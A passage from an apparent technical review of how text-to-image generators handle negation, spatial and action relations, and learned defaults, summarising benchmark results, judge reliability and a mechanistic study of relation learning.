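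Depth scores even seemed to improve under negation, from 41.7% to 44.0%, mostly because of the scoring rule. If the software can't tell which object is in front, "in front of" counts as a failure and "not in front of" counts as a success. More than half of the negated depth statements that passed did so this way.

Statements failed most often because the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden. This accounted for 41.5% of the 280,067 failures, compared with 25.9% for positive statements that the picture contradicted. Half of the experiment's 475,200 statements were negated, and the generators drew the forbidden colour, material or relation for about 49% of them.

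### Changing the text encoder

One of the eleven configurations replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on negation. If the generator fails because the original CLIP represents "red" and "non-red" too similarly, the new encoder should help. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the benchmark's margin of error of about 0.7 points.

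This is weak evidence against blaming the encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model that gets only 36.1% of single positive statements right, so it may be unable to act on a better description of what to leave out. Its denoiser was also trained on the original CLIP's vectors, and the two runs used different guidance scales, 9.0 and 7.5. Elfatairy and colleagues call the comparison suggestive rather than a causal test. It shows that installing a negation-aware encoder in an existing generator isn't guaranteed to help, but a stronger generator trained with such an encoder from the start might behave quite differently.

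### Judges have trouble with "not" as well

Elfatairy and colleagues avoided language-model judges for their main scores, and their own checks support that choice. For 600 images, people answered a separate question about each object and statement. The researchers also asked eight vision-language models the same questions in two ways. In the positive version for "a non-wooden bench", they asked whether the bench was wooden and counted "no" as a pass. In the negative version, they asked whether it was non-wooden.

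All eight judges agreed less with people when questions about negated statements were phrased negatively. Agreement fell from 0.69 to 0.50 for InternVL3.5-8B and from 0.74 to 0.67 for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best judge, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. A consistent judge would reverse its answer whenever the question changed from "wooden" to "non-wooden". Qwen3-VL-32B did so 77.5% of the time, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so only 40.7% of the time, so it usually gave the same answer to opposite questions. The detector-based scorer, which isn't given a question, reached 0.72.

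Asking one question about the whole prompt is worse still. Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement with people was then only 0.48. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest a likely reason in *TIIF-Bench*, which is that a judge that can read the full prompt may report details that are in the prompt but not in the picture. Scores that compare an image directly with a text do no better. The ranking by CLIP scores correlated modestly with the human ranking (0.39) on prompts with a single positive statement, but the correlation was about zero on prompts with a single negated statement.

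### An index of how much the negation changes

NegT2IBench never excludes a whole object, so it doesn't cover prompts like "a desk without a lamp". T2I-NSI, a benchmark Gautam and colleagues released in November 2026, does cover them. It contains 759,869 pairs of prompts about 5,082 kinds of object. Each pair has a positive prompt, such as "a tiger is present in a dense jungle clearing", and a negated one in which the tiger is absent. What is negated ranges from single objects to attributes, relations and more complex combinations.

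For each pair, the generator makes one picture per prompt, from the same seed where possible. Three models then rate how strongly the target appears in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are CLIP, a question-answering model called InstructBLIP and an object detector called Grounding DINO. They always receive a positive description, so for "an unlit lamp" they look for a lit lamp and never have to interpret the negation. The middle of the three ratings becomes the presence score. With $R^+$ as the score under the positive prompt and $R^-$ as the score under the negated one, the negation sensitivity index is

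$$\text{NSI} = R^+ - R^-.$$

The index is 1 when the target is fully present if requested and fully absent if excluded. It is 0 when the generator draws the same picture for both prompts, and negative when the target is stronger under the negated prompt.

Gautam and colleagues also sort the pairs into classes, counting the target as present if it scores at least 0.7 and absent if it scores at most 0.3. A pair is "removed" if the target is present in the first picture and absent in the second, and "partly suppressed" if the second score falls between the two thresholds. Nearly all the pairs outside the classes shown here were too weak to classify, because the target scored below 0.7 even when the prompt asked for it.

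| Generator | Pairs | Index | Present both times | Partly suppressed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 151,970 | 0.038 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 0.29% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 | 13.0% | 12.5% | 0.06% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 151,970 | 0.020 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 0.03% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 | 11.4% | 24.8% | 1.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 717 | 0.090 | 7.7% | 19.0% | 1.95% |
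| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 | 19.3% | 13.2% | 0.00% |

A different language model wrote the prompts for the closed models, and Midjourney received only syntactic negations. For a fair comparison, Gautam and colleagues also ran the closed models' prompts through the three open models. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored 0.093, against an average of 0.027 for the open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a similar lead, and Midjourney was indistinguishable from the open models.

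As expected, lexical negation was the easiest form for all three open models. FLUX.2-klein-9B had an index of 0.058 for lexical negations, 0.029 for morphological ones and 0.027 for syntactic ones. Naming the opposite seems to work better than naming the excluded thing and adding "no".

### Why 0.04 does not mean 4% correct

An index of 0.038 does not mean that only 3.8% of pictures are right. The average presence score was only about 0.65 even when the prompt asked for the target, so a generator that removed every target completely could score no higher than that. For 72% to 74% of pairs, the open models' pictures scored too low on the positive prompt to count as a success or a clear failure, and these pairs pull the average towards zero.

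The rating method lowers the index further. CLIP gave most pictures a score between 0.58 and 0.63, whatever they contained, and the detector's average score barely changed between the two prompts. For example, CLIP, the question-answering model and the detector might rate a lamp at 0.60, 0.95 and 0.65. If the generator then removes the lamp and only the question-answering model's rating changes, to 0.05, the median drops from 0.65 to 0.60. A perfect removal would therefore add only 0.05 to the index.

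Human judgments are a better guide to how often the models remove the target. Nine annotators looked at 300 pairs from each of FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image-2512 and found clean removal in 6.2% of them, compared with 0.5% for the automated scores. That is still very poor, and the target remained visible in 87.3% of the pictures made from negated prompts. Human and automated labels for individual pairs agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.09), so the class percentages in the table are rough at best.

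Inversion, where a generator draws an object such as a lamp only when told not to, hardly ever happened. Automated scoring identified five cases in about 456,000 pairs from the open models and none from the closed ones. That number was almost bound to be tiny, because inversion requires a score of 0.3 or less on the positive prompt, and only about 0.6% of pairs scored that low. The human result is more convincing, with three inversions in 600 pairs, or 0.5%.

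The elephant example is consistent with this. T2I-NSI compares "a room without an elephant" with a request for an elephant, and counts a generator as ignoring the negation if it draws one both times. It has no plain "a room" prompt, so, like NegT2IBench, it can't measure how often a negation adds something that would otherwise be absent.

### Putting the two benchmarks together

Both studies tested FLUX.2-klein-9B. The model passed 29.0% of single negated statements in NegT2IBench, but it achieved clean removal in only 0.29% of pairs in T2I-NSI, according to automated scores. Much of the gap comes from how the two benchmarks define success. NegT2IBench passes any picture in which the forbidden property is absent, even by luck, while T2I-NSI requires the generator to draw the target on request and then remove it.

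NegT2IBench's results allow a rough version of the same subtraction. FLUX.2-klein-9B drew the property in 72.8% of its pictures when the prompt required it. When the prompt forbade it, 29.0% of the pictures passed, so the property appeared in at most 71.0%. The negation therefore reduced it by at least 1.8 points. The real reduction is larger, because some of the failed pictures had missing or surplus objects instead. The reduction was at least 18.9 points for FLUX.2-dev and at least 10.0 for Janus-Pro-7B. A generator can therefore pass a fair number of negated prompts even when the negation changes its pictures very little.

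This also explains an apparent conflict over relations. In NegT2IBench, negation does less damage to relations than to colours, but in T2I-NSI, relations have the lowest index of any target for all three open models. Both results would be expected if generators draw relations unreliably even when asked to, because the positive and negated pictures would then differ little.

The benchmarks rank the generators differently. Stable Diffusion 3.5 beat Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-klein-9B on negated statements in NegT2IBench, but came last of the three in T2I-NSI. The subtraction above doesn't remove this difference. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, and T2I-NSI includes whole objects and many more ways of wording a negation, so each ranking may hold only for its own kind of prompt. Both studies support the finding that open generators usually weaken an excluded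 concept only a little, if at all, and often leave it in plain view.

### Newer generators

In T2I-NSI, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 did much better than the open models, but the excluded target was still clearly present in 11.4% of its pairs and partly suppressed in another 24.8%. These results don't support the guarantee in *No elephants*, a post by Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing. The post presented the elephant problem as solved when an earlier OpenAI generator, which made images token by token, replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. Mollick wrote that users were "guaranteed no elephants" because the language model now made the image itself.

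General benchmarks can hide this weakness. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested dozens of generators on 27 skills, including negation. Generators' average scores on the other 26 skills explained about 90% of the variation in their scores on a typical skill, but only 39% of the variation in their negation scores. A high overall score, such as the 94% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, is therefore a poor guide to whether a generator will leave something out when asked. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reads the full prompt while it scores each picture, the arrangement that Wei and colleagues warn about.

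None of these benchmarks includes GPT-Image-2 or the OpenAI generators that followed it, and a search found no independent negation scores for them, only anecdotes. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks every new generator for a spider silhouette without its left front leg. Nano Banana detected that it had failed, but its spider still had eight legs. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closest, but removed the wrong leg.

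## Asking for a relation between objects

Image generators often get relations wrong, even in prompts without negation. A relation is a requirement that links two or more objects, such as "on", "left of" or "chasing". Most relations depend on the order of the objects, so "a mouse chasing a cat" describes a different scene from "a cat chasing a mouse". A few relations, such as "near", are symmetric. "A cup near a plate" describes the same scene as "a plate near a cup", so swapping the objects can't test whether a generator follows their order.

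Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, break "a blue cube on a red sphere" into separate requirements:

$$\exists c,s:\ \text{cube}(c)\wedge\text{sphere}(s)\wedge\text{blue}(c)\wedge\text{red}(s)\wedge\text{on}(c,s)$$

The prompt "a blue cube on a red sphere" specifies two objects, a colour for each, and a relation between them. Giving each object its own colour is called attribute binding, and it can fail separately from the relation. If the image shows a red cube on a blue sphere, the relation is right but the colours are swapped. If it shows a red sphere on a blue cube, the colours are right but the wrong object is on top. Marcus and Davis (2022) noticed binding errors early on in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. The generator usually showed a requested feature somewhere in the image, but not always on the right object.

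Spatial relations are fairly easy to check by program. To check that a cube is on a sphere, Vatsa and colleagues require the bottom of the cube to be close to the top of the sphere and the two to overlap horizontally. Actions need more than a position check because they have a doer and a receiver. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) point out in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that putting a mouse behind a cat doesn't make it a chase. The mouse also has to face the cat, look at it and be running.

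### DALL·E 2 in 2022

Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran the first systematic test in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose eight physical relations, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven that involve an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". They combined these at random with twelve objects and characters to make 75 prompts, and used DALL·E 2 to generate 18 pictures for each. The 169 participants saw the pictures in a grid and selected those that matched the prompt.

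On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the pictures. The rate was 28.4% for prompts with an agent and 16.9% for physical relations, and no relation had a rate significantly above 50%. "Touching" had the highest rate, at 42%, but the rate varied widely between prompts. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". A child and a bowl probably touch in most pictures that contain both, whatever verb the prompt uses.

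Conwell and Ullman also noted that DALL·E 2 could easily draw "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". They concluded that the model had seen many spoons in cups and had not learned what "in" or "on" means. The second prompt also changes the preposition, and a cup on a spoon is physically awkward, so the pair isn't a clean reversal. Later studies swapped only the two objects.

### Captions as lists of words

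DALL·E 2 relied on CLIP, and two studies from the same year found that CLIP and similar vision-language models made little use of word order. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 400 sets of two images and two captions. The captions in each set use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores all four combinations of image and caption, and it passes only if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time. People passed 85.5% of the sets, the best model 14.5% and CLIP 8.0%.

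Winoground is small, and some of its captions are hard for other reasons, such as idioms. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues therefore built a much larger test, with 23,937 cases about relations. Each case has one photograph and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would score 50%, and CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Another model, BLIP, gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

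Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the problem to how these models are trained. CLIP is trained to pick out an image's caption from a batch of mostly unrelated captions. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, those two words are enough to identify it, and the model doesn't need their order. To test this explanation, they shuffled the words of captions in two standard image-search datasets. Most models still found the right images almost as often.

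The name "bag of words" for this behaviour needs qualifying. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to how CLIP matches text to images, not to the text or image vectors taken separately. Newer vision-language models also do far better. GPT-4.1 passes 69.75% of Winoground under the original scoring rule, according to *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

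Zhu and colleagues also report a score of 91.38% for GPT-4.1, above the human 85.5%, but the two figures are not comparable because they come from different scoring rules. Zhu and colleagues compare only the total for the correct pairing with the total for the wrong one, which raises the pass rate for guessing from one in six to one in two. Under this rule, the score for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, rises from 10.25% to 67%, which is still not very far above chance. The human figure comes from the stricter rule, and people judged one image and one caption at a time. Anyone who passes the stricter rule also passes the looser one, so people would score at least 85.5% on it and probably more.

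Vision-language models can now easily tell left from right in simple scenes. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) found that five models made no errors on synthetic images, even when the objects swapped places or roles in the question. On photographs, however, LLaVA-1.6 answered 89% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 78% of pairs in which the objects had traded places.

### Swapping the roles

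Generators improved too. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested DALL·E 3 on the 75 prompts from 2022, slightly changing 25 to satisfy its content rules and preventing GPT-4 from rewriting the prompts. DALL·E 3 beat DALL·E 2 on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%.

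Fu and colleagues then reversed 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly, and the large drops were for "on", "in" and "chasing". Agreement hardly changed for "near" and "touching", as expected of symmetric relations, or for "helping", perhaps because it is often hard to see who is helping whom. Fu and colleagues suspect that the reversed prompts were too unlike the training data, but their direct evidence is weak, since the correlation between human agreement and a prompt's probability according to GPT-3 was only 0.09. DALL·E 3 also did badly on most combinations of two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

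Image models can fail on a reversed scene even when it is plausible. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), DALL·E 3 got "a dog chasing a cat" right in 21 of 30 pictures but did far worse on "a cat chasing a dog", which does happen. The failed pictures showed either the usual roles or no chase. Weaker generators often leave out one of the objects. When the prompt was "a mouse chasing a cat", SDXL left out an animal in 12 pictures and clearly reversed the roles in only 2.

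Malakouti and Kovashka tested five image generators on ten actions, including riding, feeding and carrying, and paired the usual direction of each action with its rare opposite. A vision-language model scored every picture against both captions. When the prompt asked for the rare direction, pictures from all five generators matched the usual caption better. For DALL·E 3, the average score was 84.9 for the usual caption and 68.9 for the one in the prompt.

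These scores could exaggerate the problem, because the scoring model may give familiar captions higher scores whatever the picture shows. One way to avoid this is to score only the rare caption, on pictures made from the usual prompt and on pictures made from the rare one. If the generator ignores word order, the caption would score about the same on both sets.

| Generator | Rare caption's score on pictures from the usual prompt | Rare caption's score on pictures from the rare prompt | Difference |
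|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 57.7 | 56.6 | −1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 53.3 | 56.4 | +3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 51.3 | 59.5 | +8.2 |
| DALL·E 3 | 60.6 | 68.9 | +8.3 |
| AuraFlow2 | 60.8 | 74.6 | +13.8 |

By this measure, reversing the prompt made no useful difference to SDXL's pictures. It did affect the newer generators' pictures, but not enough for the rare caption to outscore the common one. A scorer that is poor at telling the two directions apart would also shrink these differences, so they probably understate the effect of word order.

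Malakouti and Kovashka call this failure role collapse. They argue that rarity alone can't explain it, since generators that fail on "a mouse chasing a cat" can draw "a mouse chasing a boy", which must also be rare. They attribute the failure to the many pictures of cats chasing mice. This is plausible, but a mouse also looks much less like a boy than like a cat, which may make the roles easier to keep apart. Training data probably matters in some form. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) linked success to how often captions contain each direction of a relation, and *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that some spatial terms are far more common in captions than others.

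None of these role-reversal studies tested a generator released after 2024. Tests of who does what to whom are still scarce, so *Composing People Together* (2026) introduced a new benchmark for interactions between people.

### Relations in newer generators

The best current generators do well on ordinary relations. Nano Banana Pro scores between about 92% and 97% on the relationship skills in *UniGenBench++*, from Wang, Li and colleagues. These skills are composition, similarity, inclusion and comparison, so they don't directly test role reversal.

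Longer prompts are harder. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) has separate scores for prompts with many objects, many attributes and many relations, and relations come last for each of these three generators:

| Generator | Many objects | Many attributes | Many relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 91.9 | 85.5 | 83.4 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 71.9 |

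An image can fail a spatial prompt by leaving out an object, arranging the objects wrongly, or fusing them. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) describes all three failures, using unusual prompts such as "a bus below a toothbrush". *Draw and Tell* (2026) examined rejected pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 [klein] and found that a wrong arrangement was much more common than a missing object. The two objects also overlapped far more in rejected pictures than in accepted ones, so part of the difficulty may be placing them in separate areas.

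Failures are much larger when the prompt describes a position from the perspective of an object in the scene. For example, if a prompt asks for a person facing the viewer with chopsticks in his left hand, the chopsticks should be on the right of the picture, but a generator may well put them on the left. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,200 pairs of prompts. Each pair describes the same layout, once from the viewer's perspective and once from an object's. A picture passes only if the number of objects, their positions and the directions they face are all correct.

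| Generator | Described from the viewer's side | Described from an object's side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 68.2% | 38.2% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 64.1% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen-Image 2.0 | 48.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9% | 17.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 3.7% | 2.5% |

All 22 generators did worse when the prompt described the relation from the object's perspective. The target picture was the same, so the drop in performance must come from the wording. These generators can often draw the layout but can't reliably infer it from the prompt.

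The hardest prompts require two such steps. They place a second object and set its direction from the first object's point of view, then place a third object from the second's point of view. GPT-Image-2 scored 50.9% with one step and 12.8% with two. If each step failed independently, the second score would be about 26%. Some of the extra loss comes from having more objects to draw, since the model's score on matching prompts written from the viewer's point of view also fell, from 75.1% to 56.1%.

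Having a language model work out the layout first may not be enough to get the relations between objects right. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts in *GenOlympiad*, the share of tasks on which GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, but spatial and 3D tasks improved very little.

### Inside a generator that learned relations

Benchmarks can't show how a generator turns "above" into a position. To find out, Wang, Fan and Pan trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 simple pictures. Each picture has two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The shapes are circles, squares or triangles, and the captions state one of eight directions, such as "left of" or "to the upper right of", with some variation in the phrasing. (When the shapes overlapped, the caption said which was in front.)

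The researchers compared several ways of encoding the caption. One was T5. Another gave each word a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence. These vectors contained no information about meaning or context, so the denoiser had to learn both itself. A third used the same random vectors without the position code.

The larger models learned the task whether they used T5 or random vectors with positions. They learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour went with which shape, and relations last. Wang and colleagues call the final accuracy near-perfect. The random-vector model got the relation right in only 84% of pictures in their fullest evaluation, but nearly all the other pictures had a wrong shape or colour. When the objects were right, the relation was right about 99% of the time.

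Without position codes, the model's relation accuracy was 21%. It drew the right shapes 86% of the time, but gave them the right colours in only half of those cases. When the shapes and colours were both right, it got the relation right half the time. This is the result we would expect from a model that can identify the words in a prompt but picks at random which colour belongs to which shape and which object comes first.

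In the random-vector model, two attention heads do most of the work. (A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.) Take the prompt "red square above blue circle". The first head compares each position in the picture with the word "above". Its score at position $p$ is

$$s(p) = (W_q\,e_p)\cdot(W_k\,r),$$

where $e_p$ is the code for the position, $r$ is the vector for the relation word, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. For "above", the score is highest at the top of the picture and fades smoothly towards the bottom. For "below and to the right", the pattern is the sum of the patterns for "below" and "right". The head then adds a tag to the high-scoring positions, marking them as the place for the first object.

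The second head is most active a few steps later. It links the tagged positions to the word "square" and gives them the information needed to draw one. Wang and colleagues checked this link by feeding the first head's output and bare position codes directly into the second head. The second head then attended to "square" at the tagged positions, but its attention showed no clear pattern without the tag.

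They also blocked each head's access to the relevant words. Blocking the first head lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and blocking the second lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Switching off other heads had little effect. Random placement among eight directions would be right about 12.5% of the time, so some information about the relation must still get through another way, possibly through the few weaker heads that connect the second object to the relation word.

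### One extra word

The T5 model solved the same task differently. Hiding the relation word from its denoiser made little difference, but hiding the second shape word ("circle" in the example) cut relation accuracy by 50 percentage points. T5 processes the whole sentence before the denoiser receives it, so the vector for "circle" already contains information about "above" and "square". Wang and colleagues confirmed this by editing the vector. When they subtracted the part for "lower left" and added a multiple of the part for "lower right", the object moved accordingly and kept its shape and colour.

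This shortcut worked on the wording used in training but broke easily. The training captions used "the" in phrases such as "to the left of", but never directly before a shape. The researchers added it before the second shape, as in "red square is above the blue circle", which doesn't change the meaning:

| Text encoder | Relation accuracy, training wording | Relation accuracy with "the" added |
|---|---|---|
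| Random vectors with positions | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |
| Random vectors without positions | 21% | 21% |

The T5 model still drew the right objects and matched shapes with colours slightly more often than before. But "the" shifted the vector for the second shape in nearly the same direction as "lower left" does, and the layout moved toward the lower left. Colour synonyms and changes in sentence order also made the T5 model less accurate at drawing relations.

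Wang and colleagues blame packing everything into one word's vector. The CLIP model also depended mainly on the second shape word, but "the" did not harm its performance, so packing can't be the only cause. The narrow training captions must also be partly responsible. A denoiser trained with "the" before the shapes in half its captions would probably have learned to ignore the word.

The experiment shows that this kind of denoiser can learn relations, even from word vectors with no built-in meaning, as long as the vectors encode position. It also shows that a model can score high on familiar wording with a method that fails when the wording changes trivially. The experiment is weaker evidence about mice and cats, because its pictures placed the shapes at random. Squares weren't usually above circles, so the model had no learned tendency to overcome when a prompt described the opposite arrangement.

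Wang and colleagues also looked at PixArt-Sigma, a full-sized generator that uses T5. It showed a meaningful ability to follow spatial relations for only 8 of 30 object pairs. Some objects tended to appear on the same side whatever the prompt. For "a dog is on the left of a human", one of the prompts it handled best, most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some came from the nouns. The small T5 model had barely used the relation word, so larger generators may not learn the same shortcut.

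## Learned defaults and how to tell them from other failures

A learned default is what a model tends to draw or report because its training data made it typical, regardless of the current instruction or image. For example, PixArt-Sigma tends to put certain objects on the same side of the picture, whatever the prompt. Dogs in photographs nearly always have four legs, so a generator draws four when the prompt is "a dog", which is normally what the user wants. The default causes a mistake only when it conflicts with the prompt, such as when the prompt is "a dog with five legs" and the dog still has four.

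The same mistake can have three other causes. The text encoder may have lost the information that the dog should have five legs. The generator may receive that information but be unable to draw a convincing fifth leg. Or the prompt may be ambiguous. For example, "a full glass of wine" could mean a glass filled to the brim or a normal restaurant serving, which reaches less than halfway up.

To check whether a model encoded the instruction, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the model's internal vectors. If the probe can't distinguish "five legs" from "four legs" in the text encoder's output, the denoiser probably can't either. A successful probe is weaker evidence that the denoiser uses the distinction, because a vector can contain information that the rest of the model never uses.

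Researchers can check whether a generator is able to draw something by requesting it in another way, such as attaching a sketch or asking for a change to an existing picture. If a generator can add a fifth leg to a photograph of a dog, it is able to draw a five-legged dog, so its failure on the written prompt needs another explanation.

Another useful test is to compare typical and unusual requests of equal difficulty. On a clock face, 1:50 is the mirror image of 10:10, so the hands should be equally hard to draw. If a generator gets 10:10 right and 1:50 wrong, the problem isn't drawing ability, and it isn't ambiguity either, since the two prompts differ only in the time.

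If a learned default is causing the errors, most of the wrong pictures should show whatever the generator draws when the prompt doesn't specify that detail. Clock hands that point in many different wrong directions suggest another problem.

### Watches at ten past ten

Watch advertisements have shown the hands at 10:10 for decades, and image generators usually do the same. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 generators in October 2026 with prompts for three identical clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

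Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current generators for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One prompt gave the times in digits, another described where each hand should point, and a third added a drawing of the three dials to that description. Two AI models read the clocks without access to the requested times, and their readings matched for 96% of the clocks. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures made from digits, 30% of those made from the description alone and 75% of those made from the description and drawing.

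The drawing shows that most of these generators can set the hands to unusual times. Cazzaniga points out that some also copied its plain style. Plainer dials may be easier to draw or read, so the gain may not come entirely from the hand positions.

In an earlier pilot, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. Those generators had clearly encoded the time as text, but the encoding did not affect the hands.

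The results differ greatly between generators:

| Generator | Clocks at 10:10 when no time is requested | Pictures right with digits | Pictures right with the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
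| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

MAI Image 2.5 is the clearest case of a default. It drew every clock at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, gave the time in digits or used the description, but it got every picture right when given the drawing. Ideogram 4.5 did just as badly with digits but has little tendency towards 10:10. On a second platform, it drew only 2 of 54 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt left the time open, and it got none of 18 pictures right from digits but 17 of 18 right with the drawing. Its problem seems to be turning a written time into hand positions. Krea 2 failed even with the drawing, so it may be unable to draw the requested times, or it may make poor use of attached images.

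Seedream 5 Pro always followed the digits despite its strong default. GPT 2.5 Sunburst and the related GPT 2.5 Flare drew every requested time from text alone on both platforms. So the strength of a default doesn't determine whether a generator can depart from it.

Across the 20 generators, 44% of the wrong clocks in the digits condition showed 10:10. The rest had other errors, such as swapped or overlapping hands, most of which a learned default can't explain.

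*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found the same default with a different set of prompts. The requested times varied, but 10:10 was the most common time in pictures from Flux.2 (48.0%), Nano Banana (47.0%) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (33.7%).

### Wine glasses that won't fill

In the forum thread *Why Can't ChatGPT*, ChatGPT users reported a similar problem with DALL·E, which would not fill a wine glass to the top even after they changed the prompt several times and tried to edit the picture. OpenAI released a new generator on March 25, 2025, and Windows Central reported that it could draw a glass filled to the brim. A user later suggested closing the thread because the new model had resolved the problem.

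These anecdotes don't include success rates, but they consistently suggest that the newer generator passes. The cause of the older generator's failure is less certain. A learned default is plausible because photographs rarely show wine up to the brim, and the words "to the brim" are unambiguous. Asking the older generator for the same glass filled to the brim with water or milk would be a good test. If that worked, it would show that the generator can draw a full glass and that the failure is specific to wine. The newer generator's success doesn't identify the cause, because the switch to token-by-token generation changed much more than one default.

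### Animals with an extra leg

Much of the evidence on extra legs comes from researchers who needed odd pictures to test vision-language models. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to add a leg to pictures of animals and kept only the clear results. When they asked Gemini for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

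Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, asked Gemini to change the number of an animal's legs, the colour of an animal or the shape of a traffic sign. Two people then checked each picture without knowing what it was meant to show. They accepted 36.4% of the leg edits, compared with 88.9% of the colour edits and 90.2% of the shape edits.

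The extra-leg failures probably come from both a learned default and difficulty drawing the leg. A pink frog is about as unusual as a three-legged one, so departing from a default can't be the whole difficulty. An added leg needs a joint, a place to attach and a believable position, while a new colour leaves the animal's shape unchanged. The checkers also rejected pictures in which the legs were hard to tell apart.

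Newer generators can produce such pictures. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana to make 554 altered images, including a rabbit with four ears, and regenerated any that failed a manual check. Because of these retries, we can't use this collection to estimate how often a first attempt works. In Keleher's spider test, ChatGPT Images 2.0 also produced a leg count other than the usual eight.

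### Ordinary and rule-breaking prompts

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of typical and untypical requests in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*. They wrote 1,092 groups of matched prompts about subjects such as physics and biology. In each group, one prompt follows a real-world law, and another changes the law and states what the picture should show as a result. A vision-language model scored the pictures from 0 to 1.

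All 14 generators did worse when the prompt broke a law. Nano Banana Pro's score fell from 0.95 to 0.67, FLUX.2-dev's from 0.81 to 0.42 and Qwen-Image's from 0.83 to 0.35. The scoring rule may exaggerate these drops, because it gave a score of zero to an altered scene whenever the generator had scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version. The altered scenes may also be harder to draw for reasons unrelated to how common they are.

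To get around the defaults, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of objects or attributes with descriptive phrases, so that the name could not bring up the usual picture. Scores rose for all ten open generators in this test, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Lei and colleagues conclude that defaults attached to names play a part but are not the main cause. The test can't rule out defaults attached to the concept itself, since a good description of a dog may bring up a four-legged animal just as the word "dog" does.

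### Defaults in models that read images

A learned default overrides the prompt in an image generator, and it can override the image in a vision-language model that answers questions. Vo and colleagues showed this with 1,392 test images from seven domains, including animals, logos, flags and chess boards. In most of the images, they changed one familiar detail, such as by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They then asked five leading models, in neutrally worded questions, to count the legs, stripes or pieces.

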